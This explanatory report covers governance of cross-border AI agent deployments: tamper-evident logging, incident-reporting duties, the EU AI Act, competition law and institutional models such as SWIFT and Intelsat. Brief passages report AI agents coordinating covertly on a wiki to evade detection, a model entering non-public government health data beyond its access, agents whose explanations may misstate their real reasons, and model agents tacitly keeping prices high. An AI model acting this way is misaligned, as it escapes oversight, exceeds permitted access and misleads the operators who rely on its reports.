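To reconstruct events, investigators must find one shipment's records in three logs. When the forwarder's agent starts work on a shipment, its software can create a random trace number and attach it to every message about that shipment. The port operator and the broker record the same number beside their own entries. The World Wide Web Consortium has standardised a format for such numbers, which engineers use to follow a request through many computers. The wiki investigators had no shared number, so they had to match odd usernames and repeated phrases.

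Each company also needs to show that it hasn't rewritten its log since the incident. Its software can do this as follows:

1. It computes a hash of each entry together with the previous entry's hash, so that a change to one entry alters every later hash.
2. Every ten minutes it closes a segment and signs the last hash, the times covered and the number of entries.
3. It sends the signed statement to the other two companies, but not the entries.
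4. After an incident, it hands over the segment, and the others recompute the hashes and compare them with the signed statement.

A segment may include other customers' shipments. If the software arranges the hashes in a tree, as public logs of web certificates do, the company can reveal one entry and prove it belongs to the segment without revealing the rest.

The clocks may still disagree. Suppose the logs hold these entries under one trace number:

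| Company | Time on its own clock | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarder | 09:14:10 | Sends a weight of 3,800 kg |
| Port operator | 09:13:20 | Receives the weight |
| Port operator | 09:13:25 | Sends a confirmation |
| Forwarder | 09:14:20 | Receives the confirmation |

The port operator seems to have received the message 50 seconds before the forwarder sent it, so its clock must be at least 50 seconds behind the forwarder's. The confirmation can't have arrived before the port operator sent it, so the difference is at most 55 seconds. Investigators can place the port operator's other entries on the forwarder's clock to within five seconds, as long as neither clock has drifted much.

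A valid signature proves that someone with the company's key signed those entries and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are true. If the port's agent wrote "weight checked" without checking, the false entry would still have a valid signature. The log may also be incomplete, because a company can leave out an entry before signing. The forwarder's log would reveal a missing message, but not a missing record of a decision made inside the port operator's system. Someone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures. And an agent's written explanation may not describe the real cause of its action, even if the signature shows that the text is unaltered.

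### Reporting rules and channels

Reporting an incident to a government rarely alerts other operators. The table compares the main duties and channels with OpenAI's voluntary procedure. In EU law, a "provider" is the company that puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name.

| | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Are other operators told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on high-risk systems | The system's provider | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Within 15 days of learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Not under this duty |
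| EU rules on the most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code adds deadlines | No general duty |
| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone who adopts it | Whichever body collects the reports | No deadline | Only if that body publishes them |
| US–China channel | Either government | The other government | No published deadline | No published arrangement |
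| OpenAI's procedure | OpenAI | The public | 6 or 12 business days; longer for complex cases | Yes, if they read the notice |

The rule in the first row may not bind anyone yet. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but a law amending the AI Act postponed much of the regime for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cooley, that law has been in force since 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that chapter III, sections 1 to 3, will now apply to many of these systems from 2 December 2027. Those sections define a high-risk system, so it is unclear whether a provider has to report before then. They also contain a separate duty to tell distributors and some operators about a system that breaks the rules.

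The reporting duty for general-purpose models is in a different article, and the European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover it. The duty applies only to models that the EU classes as carrying "systemic risk". The trade publication ComplexDiscovery reported that the AI Office's power to enforce the duty was still due to start in August 2026. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

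Constantin notes that the code of practice OpenAI signed allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly either. The misread cargo weights would probably fall outside both EU duties unless somebody was hurt, since the freight model is small and cargo paperwork is not listed as a high-risk use.

OpenAI published its reporting procedure on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that cases ready for disclosure become public within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties generally go on a slower track, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. Incidents that cross operators are therefore likely to take the longest to disclose, although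 outsiders need a warning most urgently in those cases.

### The OECD's records of one incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It lists 29 items that an incident report can contain, seven of them mandatory for anyone using the framework. The framework creates no duty to report, but the European Commission is trying to align its own reporting with it.

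The OECD also runs a public monitor that gathers incidents from news stories, and at least three of its entries describe the wiki case. The activity began in May 2026, but *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates it to spring 2024 and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates it to May 2023. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, combines it with an attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI describes as unrelated. The text of the entries is labelled as AI-generated.

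Anyone using these entries to count incidents by year would find one in 2023, another in 2024, and none in the year the incident happened. An operator searching for similar cases could also mistake three summaries of the same reporting for independent evidence. Computer security largely solved this problem in 1999 with the CVE list, which gives each publicly known software flaw one number that everyone uses. Each AI incident also needs a shared number, assigned by whoever first confirms the incident, with later reports added to the same record.

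### The US–China incident channel

On 21 September 2026, ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that the United States was proposing a system for alerting China to AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced that they had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

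The agreement left most of the work undone. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as a future proposal from Washington. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

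In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send urgent messages about cyber incidents through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which were already staffed around the clock. The United States used this channel in October 2016 to complain about Russian interference in its election. The message reached the right office but didn't settle the dispute.

A channel between two governments also leaves out other governments and operators. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Nothing announced about the US–China channel would require either government to alert Australia or pass a warning to a port operator in Singapore.

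## Meeting several countries' laws at once

The misread cargo weights involve at least three legal systems. German and European Union (EU) law applies to the forwarder, Singaporean law to the port operator and Brazilian law to the broker. Some laws also apply abroad, so the broker can owe duties under EU law without having an office in Europe. A company in this position can work through four steps:

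1. List the laws. For each deployment, write down where the operator is based, where the servers are, whose personal data the agents read, where people use the output, and which customers have rules of their own, such as a defence ministry. Each answer can bring in another country's law.
2. Compare the duties, separating those that are merely stricter in one country from those that contradict one another.
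3. Choose a response for each duty.
4. Record who made the choice, which version of the law they relied on, and when someone has to review it.

Most apparent conflicts between countries' laws are only differences in strictness. Suppose one country requires companies to keep their agents' logs for at least six months, another requires at least 12, and a third allows at most 24. Any period from 12 to 24 months satisfies all three. A single period works whenever the longest minimum is no longer than the shortest maximum. If the third country cut its limit to nine months, no single period would work, and the companies would have to keep separate logs.

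Other conflicts cannot be resolved by changing a setting. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without the Chinese government's approval. If the forwarder kept logs at an office in Shanghai and a German court ordered it to produce them, it might not be able to obey both the court and the Chinese law. The forwarder has to consider this before choosing where to store the logs.

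The record in step 4 matters because several companies can change how one deployment behaves. If the developer adds a filter to satisfy one country's law, the forwarder's agents may start refusing requests that are lawful everywhere else. Without a record, the forwarder could mistake the refusals for a fault and try to work around it.

### Four responses to differing rules

| Response | Cost | Effect on coordination |
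|---|---|---|
| One strictest rule for all | Every company pays for the toughest country's rule | Deployments follow the same rule, so one set of tests covers them |
| Separate settings by country | Engineers and lawyers maintain each setting | Agents can still deal with one another but may treat the same request differently |
| No cross-border exchange | Lost trade, or clerks doing the work by hand | Messages stop, but the deployments can still act alike |
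| Mutual recognition | Governments negotiate for years and must trust foreign tests | One approval works in several countries, and so does any mistake in it |

Suppose Brazil required a person to approve every customs document that an agent prepares, and each approval took three minutes. If the forwarder prepares 1,000 documents a day, 100 of them for Brazil, applying the rule to all of them would take 50 hours of clerks' time a day, while applying it only to the Brazilian ones would take five. However, separate settings create more pairings to test, as a mix of models does, so one strict rule for every country is better when a duty takes little work, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. A company can choose differently for each duty.

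Stopping deployments from exchanging information does little about the mistakes they share, though it looks safest to a lawyer. A ban that also covered incident reports would make those mistakes worse, because a company that found a fault could no longer warn the others.

Mutual recognition is the most promising approach but the least developed. Onikepe (2024), in *Interoperability in AI Governance*, reports that an expert workshop suggested joint testing and mutual recognition of certificates among national AI safety institutes, whose legal powers differ widely. Common technical standards may be an easier start. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, point out that a company meeting the EU's recognised standards is presumed to comply with the EU AI Act. They add that standards bodies usually give each country one vote, so small countries may achieve more there than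 by passing laws they can't enforce abroad. But the EU's standards have been slow to arrive, which is one reason it postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and its home regulator

Aviation regulators have relied on a form of mutual recognition for decades. The authority in the manufacturer's country certifies a new aircraft type, and other authorities usually accept much of that work after a lighter review. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

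Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave it wrong readings. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of how MCAS worked.

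| Authority | Stopped flights | Cleared the aircraft to return | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021; first passenger flight in January 2023 | 33 months; 46 to the first flight |
| Singapore | 12 March 2019 | September 2021 | 30 months |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 | 22 months |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 | 22 months |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 | 20 months |

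On 11 March the FAA was still telling other authorities that the aircraft was airworthy. It grounded the aircraft two days later, after regulators in most other large markets had done so. Passengers elsewhere were safer because their regulators could act without waiting for the FAA.

A home regulator usually knows the product best, but much of its knowledge comes from the manufacturer. If 50 countries accept its approval without doing their own checks, their approvals amount to a single judgement, just as the answers from 50 copies of one model would. The EU's regulator, EASA, did its own review of the Boeing 737 MAX before the aircraft returned to service. It largely agreed with the US regulator, the FAA, but added conditions, such as letting pilots silence a false stall warning and temporarily barring some autopilot landings.

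Independent reviews caused delays. For two months, American airlines could fly the repaired aircraft at home but not to the EU, and Singapore took another seven months to approve it. Trade disputes may also have contributed to China's delay, so the extra time may not all have gone into safety.

For the freight model, regulators could accept the home country's routine tests but ask for the underlying results, repeat the tests where a failure would do the most harm, and keep the right to stop local use immediately. This would be harder than in aviation because nobody has a list of the model's copies, and because the FAA approved a fixed design, whereas the broker retrained its copy and is the only one to have tested it.

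### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build from them. A model's provider, normally its developer, must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the provider releases the weights under a genuinely open licence, the first two duties apply only if the model poses "systemic risk".

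The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must manage the system's risks, test it and document it. The operator, which the Act calls the "deployer", must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of someone else's system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the forwarder used its booking assistant to rank applicants for drivers' jobs, it would take on the provider's duties for that use. The original provider would generally have to help by providing information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

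Developers therefore have a reason to state what their products are not for. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, draft EU guidance would apply the high-risk duties to companies offering multi-purpose systems, including agent platforms, unless they consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts.

The July 2026 amendments moved several dates. The table combines timelines from Data Protection Report (2026), the Slovenian regulator AKOS and the law firm Steptoe.

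| Date | What begins to apply | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI | Providers and operators |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties | Providers or operators, depending on the duty |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on generating non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; labelling of synthetic content by systems marketed before August 2026 | Providers and operators for the bans; providers for labelling |
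| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring | Providers and operators |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Providers and operators |

The newest bans divide responsibility by what each company controls. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars a provider from marketing a system meant to produce the banned images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. An operator breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose. When someone gets around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the text mentions open-source releases. This suggests that a developer need not recall weights that others have downloaded, which would be impossible.

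The same regulation narrows the definition of a "safety component", a category that can make a system high-risk. Software meant only to improve efficiency or automate work no longer qualifies, so a yard-planning tool in a European port would probably not count as one unless its provider intended it to prevent accidents.

The later dates also affect updates. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and Cuatrecasas reports that the amendments clarify this grace period. An operator could therefore have a legal reason to delay a substantial update that its partners want everyone to install.

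### Who is the provider of the broker's modified copy?

Suppose the broker's agents prepare a summary of Brazilian import requirements, and the forwarder's staff in Hamburg use it to decide how to pack the machine parts. The Act covers providers and operators outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it. Its preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, which fits a summary written for the forwarder. A declaration that the broker files in São Paulo and nobody uses in Europe would not make the Act apply.

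The developer is the provider of the original model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat someone who retrains a general-purpose model as a new model provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A common estimate is

computing operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the freight model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the original training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold, a third of that, is 2.4 × 10²³. The broker's retraining on 200 million tokens of customs documents took about 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/25,000 of the threshold, so the developer remains the model's provider.

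The broker, however, is probably the provider of the *system*. It combined the retrained weights with instructions and a customs database, and it runs the result under its own name. It is also the operator, because it uses the system for its own business. Its status as provider is not certain, because the Act defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for use in the EU, and the broker's servers are in Brazil. But the rule on output would achieve little if it excluded every foreign company that built a system for itself.

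The forwarder only reads the summary, so it isn't the operator of the broker's system. It would become an operator if it ran the broker's copy itself, and a provider if it sold the copy to other forwarders under its own name.

The broker has few duties under the Act today, because preparing customs papers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It should help its staff understand AI, and its system must tell people when they are talking to a machine. If the two companies later used the copy to assess job applicants in Germany, the high-risk duties would apply from December 2027, and a provider based in Brazil would have to appoint a representative in the EU.

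Enforcement is a separate difficulty. Hacker and colleagues argue that countries that mainly use foreign models can still regulate well, because operators are numerous, local and less powerful than the big developers. This applies to the forwarder, but the broker has sent only its output to Germany, so a German authority would find the forwarder much easier to question. The forwarder should therefore require its foreign partners by contract to supply documents and keep logs.

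### Sending data across borders

The name and telephone number of the buyer's warehouse manager are personal data, while a container's weight is not. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, the forwarder needs a legal basis to send personal data outside the European Economic Area. Letting someone abroad view data stored in Germany can count as sending it.

The simplest legal basis for sending personal data out of the EU is a finding by the European Commission that the other country protects the data adequately. The Commission proposed one for Brazil in September 2025. For countries without such a finding, such as Singapore, companies usually sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses and assess whether local law would prevent the recipient from honouring them. An exception for transfers needed to perform a contract can cover an occasional shipment, but it is a poor basis for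 thousands of automated messages a day.

The companies also have to trace the data's route through the model. If the forwarder's agent sends a contract passage to the developer's service in another country, that is one transfer, and the agent's later message to the broker is another. Running the model in Germany would remove the first transfer but not the second. Brazil and Singapore have their own transfer rules, so the companies need to check the replies too.

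The list of fields that agents may send to each partner can prevent many of the legal problems, because data that never leaves Germany needs no legal basis for transfer abroad. Logs are harder to restrict this way, because investigators may need to see full messages. The companies should agree in advance who will remove personal details from a log extract before it is shared.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

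Governments also restrict models for security reasons, which can stop two companies from using the same one. The US Department of Defense had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 when it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so it had to bring its challenges in two courts.

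In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed one company's financial losses against judges managing how the department obtains AI during an active conflict. The final rulings also differed. Lin decided for Anthropic on 27 August, and the appeals court decided for the government, by two votes to one, on 25 September.

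The government argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that might limit its operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said that examining today's model would resolve little because the department will need a totally different one in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas' majority opinion later held that the statute concerns what a supplier does, whatever its motive.

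Anthropic answers that Congress wrote the law to counter hostile states and saboteurs, and that the company had stated its terms openly. Judge Karen Henderson agreed in dissent. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority treats ordinary licence terms as a security threat.

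The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the most useful technical finding, that Anthropic had no backdoor access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. Anthropic's restrictions there were purely contractual, and it could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used the model. The government had dropped its claim of backdoor access and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The finding on access gives less reason to fear that a developer could switch off a working model, but it doesn't resolve Katsas's point about future versions, which the developer would still have to supply.

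On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

If the forwarder carried cargo under an American defence contract, it might have to keep a designated model out of that work while its partners continued to use the model everywhere. The extent of a designation's effect on a contractor's other business is also in dispute. Hegseth had barred defence contractors from any dealings with Anthropic, but Lin held that he had no authority to do so.

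### American concern about Chinese models

Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives published a report on Chinese downloadable models on 20 November 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China compare these models with Huawei network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They consider models harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into products without disclosing its origin. They also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, a Chinese developer, for a few thousand dollars. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive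 infrastructure.

The committees' own evidence also supports the companies that use the models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees accept that hosting a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China, and that no American model yet matches the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility together.

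The Huawei comparison seems strongest on dependence and weakest on data. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a model file stored on Airbnb's servers, but the developer can stop publishing new versions or change the licence. The committees report that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, which is expensive but far quicker than replacing a national telephone network. Hosting a model domestically wouldn't reveal a hidden fault in its weights, so there is reason to test every widely used model, wherever its developer is based.

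A rule against Chinese models would divide the freight model's users if its developer were Chinese. The forwarder's American branch might have to switch to another model while the port operator and the broker kept the original. The agents could still exchange messages, but the companies would have to do the extra testing and upkeep that a mix of models requires.

### Developers' own country restrictions

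Developers sometimes exclude countries even when no government has ordered them to. In July 2024 OpenAI blocked access from China to its programming interface. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries it doesn't serve, including China. Under that rule, a port operator in Singapore could lose access because of its shareholders. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models doesn't allow companies based in the EU to use them, though Europeans may use products that others have built with them.

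Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel companies to share data with the state, and that a subsidiary abroad could pass on what it learns about the model. The opposing argument, which can also be true, is that exclusion pushes these companies towards downloadable models, which no developer can control. Operators planning to share a model should check each partner's location and ownership before signing anything, and agree on a substitute in case the developer's list changes.

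### When coordination breaks competition law

In simulated markets, agents from the same model family kept prices high without any agreement. That alone generally would not breach the main American and European prohibitions on collusion. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers agreements that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation. Rival forwarders probably comply with both laws if they independently download the same model, use only their own data and set their own prices, even if those prices converge.

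In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that Las Vegas Strip hotels' licences for the same pricing software did not by themselves restrain competition between the hotels. On appeal, the customers who sued no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with one another, and the case did not involve the software pooling the hotels' confidential data.

Pooling such data is much riskier. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, because its software drew on competing landlords' private lease data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' non-public data to recommend current rents and would train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. A freight service that retrained a model on several forwarders' recent quotes and then advised all of them on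 prices would look very similar. California has gone further and, since January 2026, has forbidden anyone to coerce a business into adopting a price recommended by an algorithm that several firms share.

In *Eturas*, a 2016 case, the administrator of a shared Lithuanian travel booking system sent agencies a message saying that it would cap online discounts at 3%. The EU's highest court held that national judges could presume that an agency aware of the message had taken part in the plan, unless it objected publicly, reported the plan or showed in some other way that it had not taken part. In a 2024 case about Portuguese banks, the same court held that exchanging information about intended loan terms can break the law even without an agreement on prices.

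Discussing how AI systems behave is usually lawful, and rival forwarders need to do it to find shared faults. But their instructions to the model may contain their commercial plans. A forwarder can safely tell rivals that the model misreads a certain cargo notice, but it should not show them its instructions to its agents on how far to undercut a competitor or how much to charge during a strike. A lawyer should approve the agenda before competitors meet.

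The port operator doesn't compete with the forwarders, but if its agent told one forwarder what another planned to charge, and both adjusted their prices, authorities might treat all three as a cartel with the port at its centre.

*Eturas* also leaves unsettled whether a forwarder knows about a rival agent's proposal for a minimum price if the forwarder's own agent has read it but no employee has. A court may have to decide that. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, companies are responsible for their pricing algorithms much as they are for their employees, so the forwarder shouldn't count on ignorance as a defence. Its software should block any competitor's message about future prices before it reaches the pricing agent, send back a refusal and alert a lawyer.

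## Choosing an institution to run the arrangement

Rival forwarders may lawfully discuss the faults they share, but somebody has to call the meetings, add up the error counts, number the incidents and keep a list of whom to telephone. The companies could set up a neutral body to do this. Its founders would have to settle seven things:

1. who may join;
2. who pays;
3. how many votes each member has;
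4. how the body checks that members keep the rules;
5. what it can do to a member that breaks them;
6. how a member leaves;
7. which state can coerce the body.

Every institution has an office, a bank and suppliers, and a government with power over any of these can make demands that members in other countries would refuse. Founders can easily overlook this risk until there is a crisis.

People have had to answer the same questions for four older networks: the internet's root servers, continental Europe's electricity grid, the bank messaging network SWIFT and the satellite organisation Intelsat.

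### The root servers

Twelve organisations, among them universities, companies and NASA, run the servers that distribute the DNS root zone, whose signing key ICANN replaced in October 2026. *The Governance of the Root of the DNS* (Huston, 2025) reports that in the late 1980s Jon Postel, who then ran IANA, asked a few capable and willing organisations in different regions to provide the service, without contracts or payment. Each still pays its own costs, and there is no procedure for adding or removing one.

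This loose arrangement works because the operators have almost nothing to decide. ICANN's processes determine what goes into the root zone, the American company Verisign produces the file, and the operators commit to publishing it unchanged. A resolver that checks signatures can detect a false record, whoever supplied it.

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's deputy prime minister wrote to ICANN asking for sanctions (Fedorov, 2022). He asked it to withdraw Russia's top-level domains, including .ru, and to shut down the root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg (Digital Watch, *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space*). ICANN refused, saying it had "no sanction-levying authority" (Digital Watch, *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off from the domain space*).

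Shutting down the servers would have done little. An engineer who signed as drc on a mailing list for network operators pointed out that Russian queries would only take slightly longer, unless someone also blocked them at the border. Deleting .ru from the file would have been far more serious. ICANN and Verisign had the technical ability to do it, so .ru depended on ICANN's view of its own mandate for protection. Nine of the twelve operators are American, including ICANN and Verisign, so the United States has the most means of coercing the system.

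The lack of authority that frustrated Ukraine would also prevent action against a negligent operator. A working group spent nearly four years and 59 teleconferences on a remedy, which it approved by consensus on 18 February 2026 (Verd, 2026, *Root Server System Governance Working Group (GWG) Deliverables*). According to RIPE NCC (2025), which operates one of the root servers, the draft plan included a council with 12 votes for the operators, 12 for the registries that run top-level domains, and three non-voting members. The council would handle finance, monitoring, and the appointment and removal of operators.

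Huston, who took part in the group as a liaison, thought the draft largely preserved existing arrangements. Every operator had insisted on its own seat in the group, and the draft left the future council to decide how to remove an operator and who would fund the new structure. He prefers a technical solution in which each resolver keeps a complete copy of the root zone and checks it against a signed digest, so that it no longer matters where the copy came from.

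### The continental European grid

National transmission operators run the continental European grid and keep its power stations in step at 50 hertz. A 2017 EU regulation sets common operating rules, and a contract among the operators extends similar rules to countries outside the EU, such as Switzerland and Serbia. The operators share the grid's fast reserve of 3,000 megawatts in proportion to the electricity each area generates and consumes. When operators cannot agree on a proposal under the EU rules, it passes if operators from 55% of the member states concerned, representing 65% of those states' population, support it.

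A dispute between Serbia and Kosovo tested these rules in 2018. From mid-January Kosovo drew more electricity than it supplied, and Serbia's operator, which was responsible for balancing the wider area, did not make up the difference. Serbia does not recognise Kosovo's independence, so both sides treated the matter as political as well as technical. The shortfall reached 113 gigawatt-hours and pulled the average frequency down to 49.996 hertz. Clocks that keep time by counting the grid's cycles, such as those in ovens, lost about seven seconds a day. By early March they were nearly six minutes slow across the continent.

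The operators' association, ENTSO-E, knew the size and location of the shortfall because meters record the power crossing each border. It could publish the facts and appeal to governments, but it had no penalty it could impose quickly, and disconnecting an area can endanger its neighbours. The shortfall stopped in early March, and the operators then ran the grid slightly fast until the clocks were right again in early April. The underlying dispute lasted until December 2020, when Kosovo's operator began balancing its own area jointly with Albania's.

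Leaving such a grid takes much longer than the notice period. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave six months' notice before leaving the Russian-controlled grid for the continental European one in February 2025, but they had spent years and about €1.6 billion preparing.

### SWIFT

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks without holding any of the money. Banks from 15 countries founded it in 1973 as a cooperative under Belgian law, and more than 11,000 institutions now use it. Members hold shares according to how much they use the network. The six countries with the most shares can each nominate two of the 25 directors, and the next ten can nominate one each. The National Bank of Belgium leads a group of central banks that oversees SWIFT, mostly by persuasion.

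In February 2016 thieves used the Bangladeshi central bank's SWIFT connection to steal $81 million. SWIFT then began requiring every user to declare each year whether it meets a list of security controls. It can report non-compliant users to their national supervisors. As a stronger sanction, it can disconnect them, and governments have also used disconnection for their own purposes.

SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012 on the EU's orders, and reconnected most of them in 2016 after a nuclear agreement with Iran. By November 2018, the United States had left that agreement and was restoring its own sanctions. The American treasury secretary warned that SWIFT could be sanctioned if it served certain Iranian banks. The EU still supported the agreement and had a law forbidding European companies to comply with those American measures. SWIFT suspended the banks that month anyway, citing the stability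 of the financial system.

SWIFT's Belgian headquarters and a European law did not protect it, because its members needed access to dollars. Russia and China have since built their own messaging or payment systems, which their banks can use as a partial substitute if SWIFT disconnects them.

### Intelsat

Governments set up Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, by signing a treaty. Each government, or a telecommunications company it chose, then signed an operating agreement, supplied capital and used the satellites. Intelsat began in 1964 with the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Votes were based on how much each member used the satellites, which gave the United States about 60% at the start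 and never less than half. The most important decisions also needed 12.5% of the vote from other members, so the United States could block any decision but couldn't pass the most important ones alone.

The permanent treaty, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971), reduced that power. Each state had one vote in the assembly of governments. On the board, which ran the satellites, votes were still weighted by use of the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them, and any excess was split equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes.

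In the freight example, votes tied to use would give the forwarder exactly the two-thirds needed to decide alone. With a 40% cap, the remaining 26.7 percentage points would be split equally between the others, leaving the port operator with 38.3% and the broker with 21.7%. The forwarder and the port operator could then reach two-thirds together, but neither could reach it with only the broker. The broker's share would have more than doubled, yet its vote would never change a result. A cap therefore needs a second rule, such as Intelsat's count of governors, to give small members any influence.

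A member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice. The Republic of China (Taiwan) did so in December 1976, and the People's Republic of China joined eight months later. The treaty was weakest on competition, where the assembly could only make recommendations. A member that wanted a separate international satellite system had to consult the assembly about technical compatibility and "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, but it did not have to follow the assembly's advice.

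The United States tested that rule in 1984, when Reagan declared in *Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems* that separate systems were "required in the national interest" and promised to consult Intelsat about them. According to Goodale's *The New Cable-TV Act*, Intelsat had campaigned against the order for two years and was urging other members to block new systems. But the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout* reports that roughly half of Intelsat's traffic began or ended in the United States. The country could therefore draw away much of Intelsat's business without leaving the treaty. American regulators began licensing competitors in 1985.

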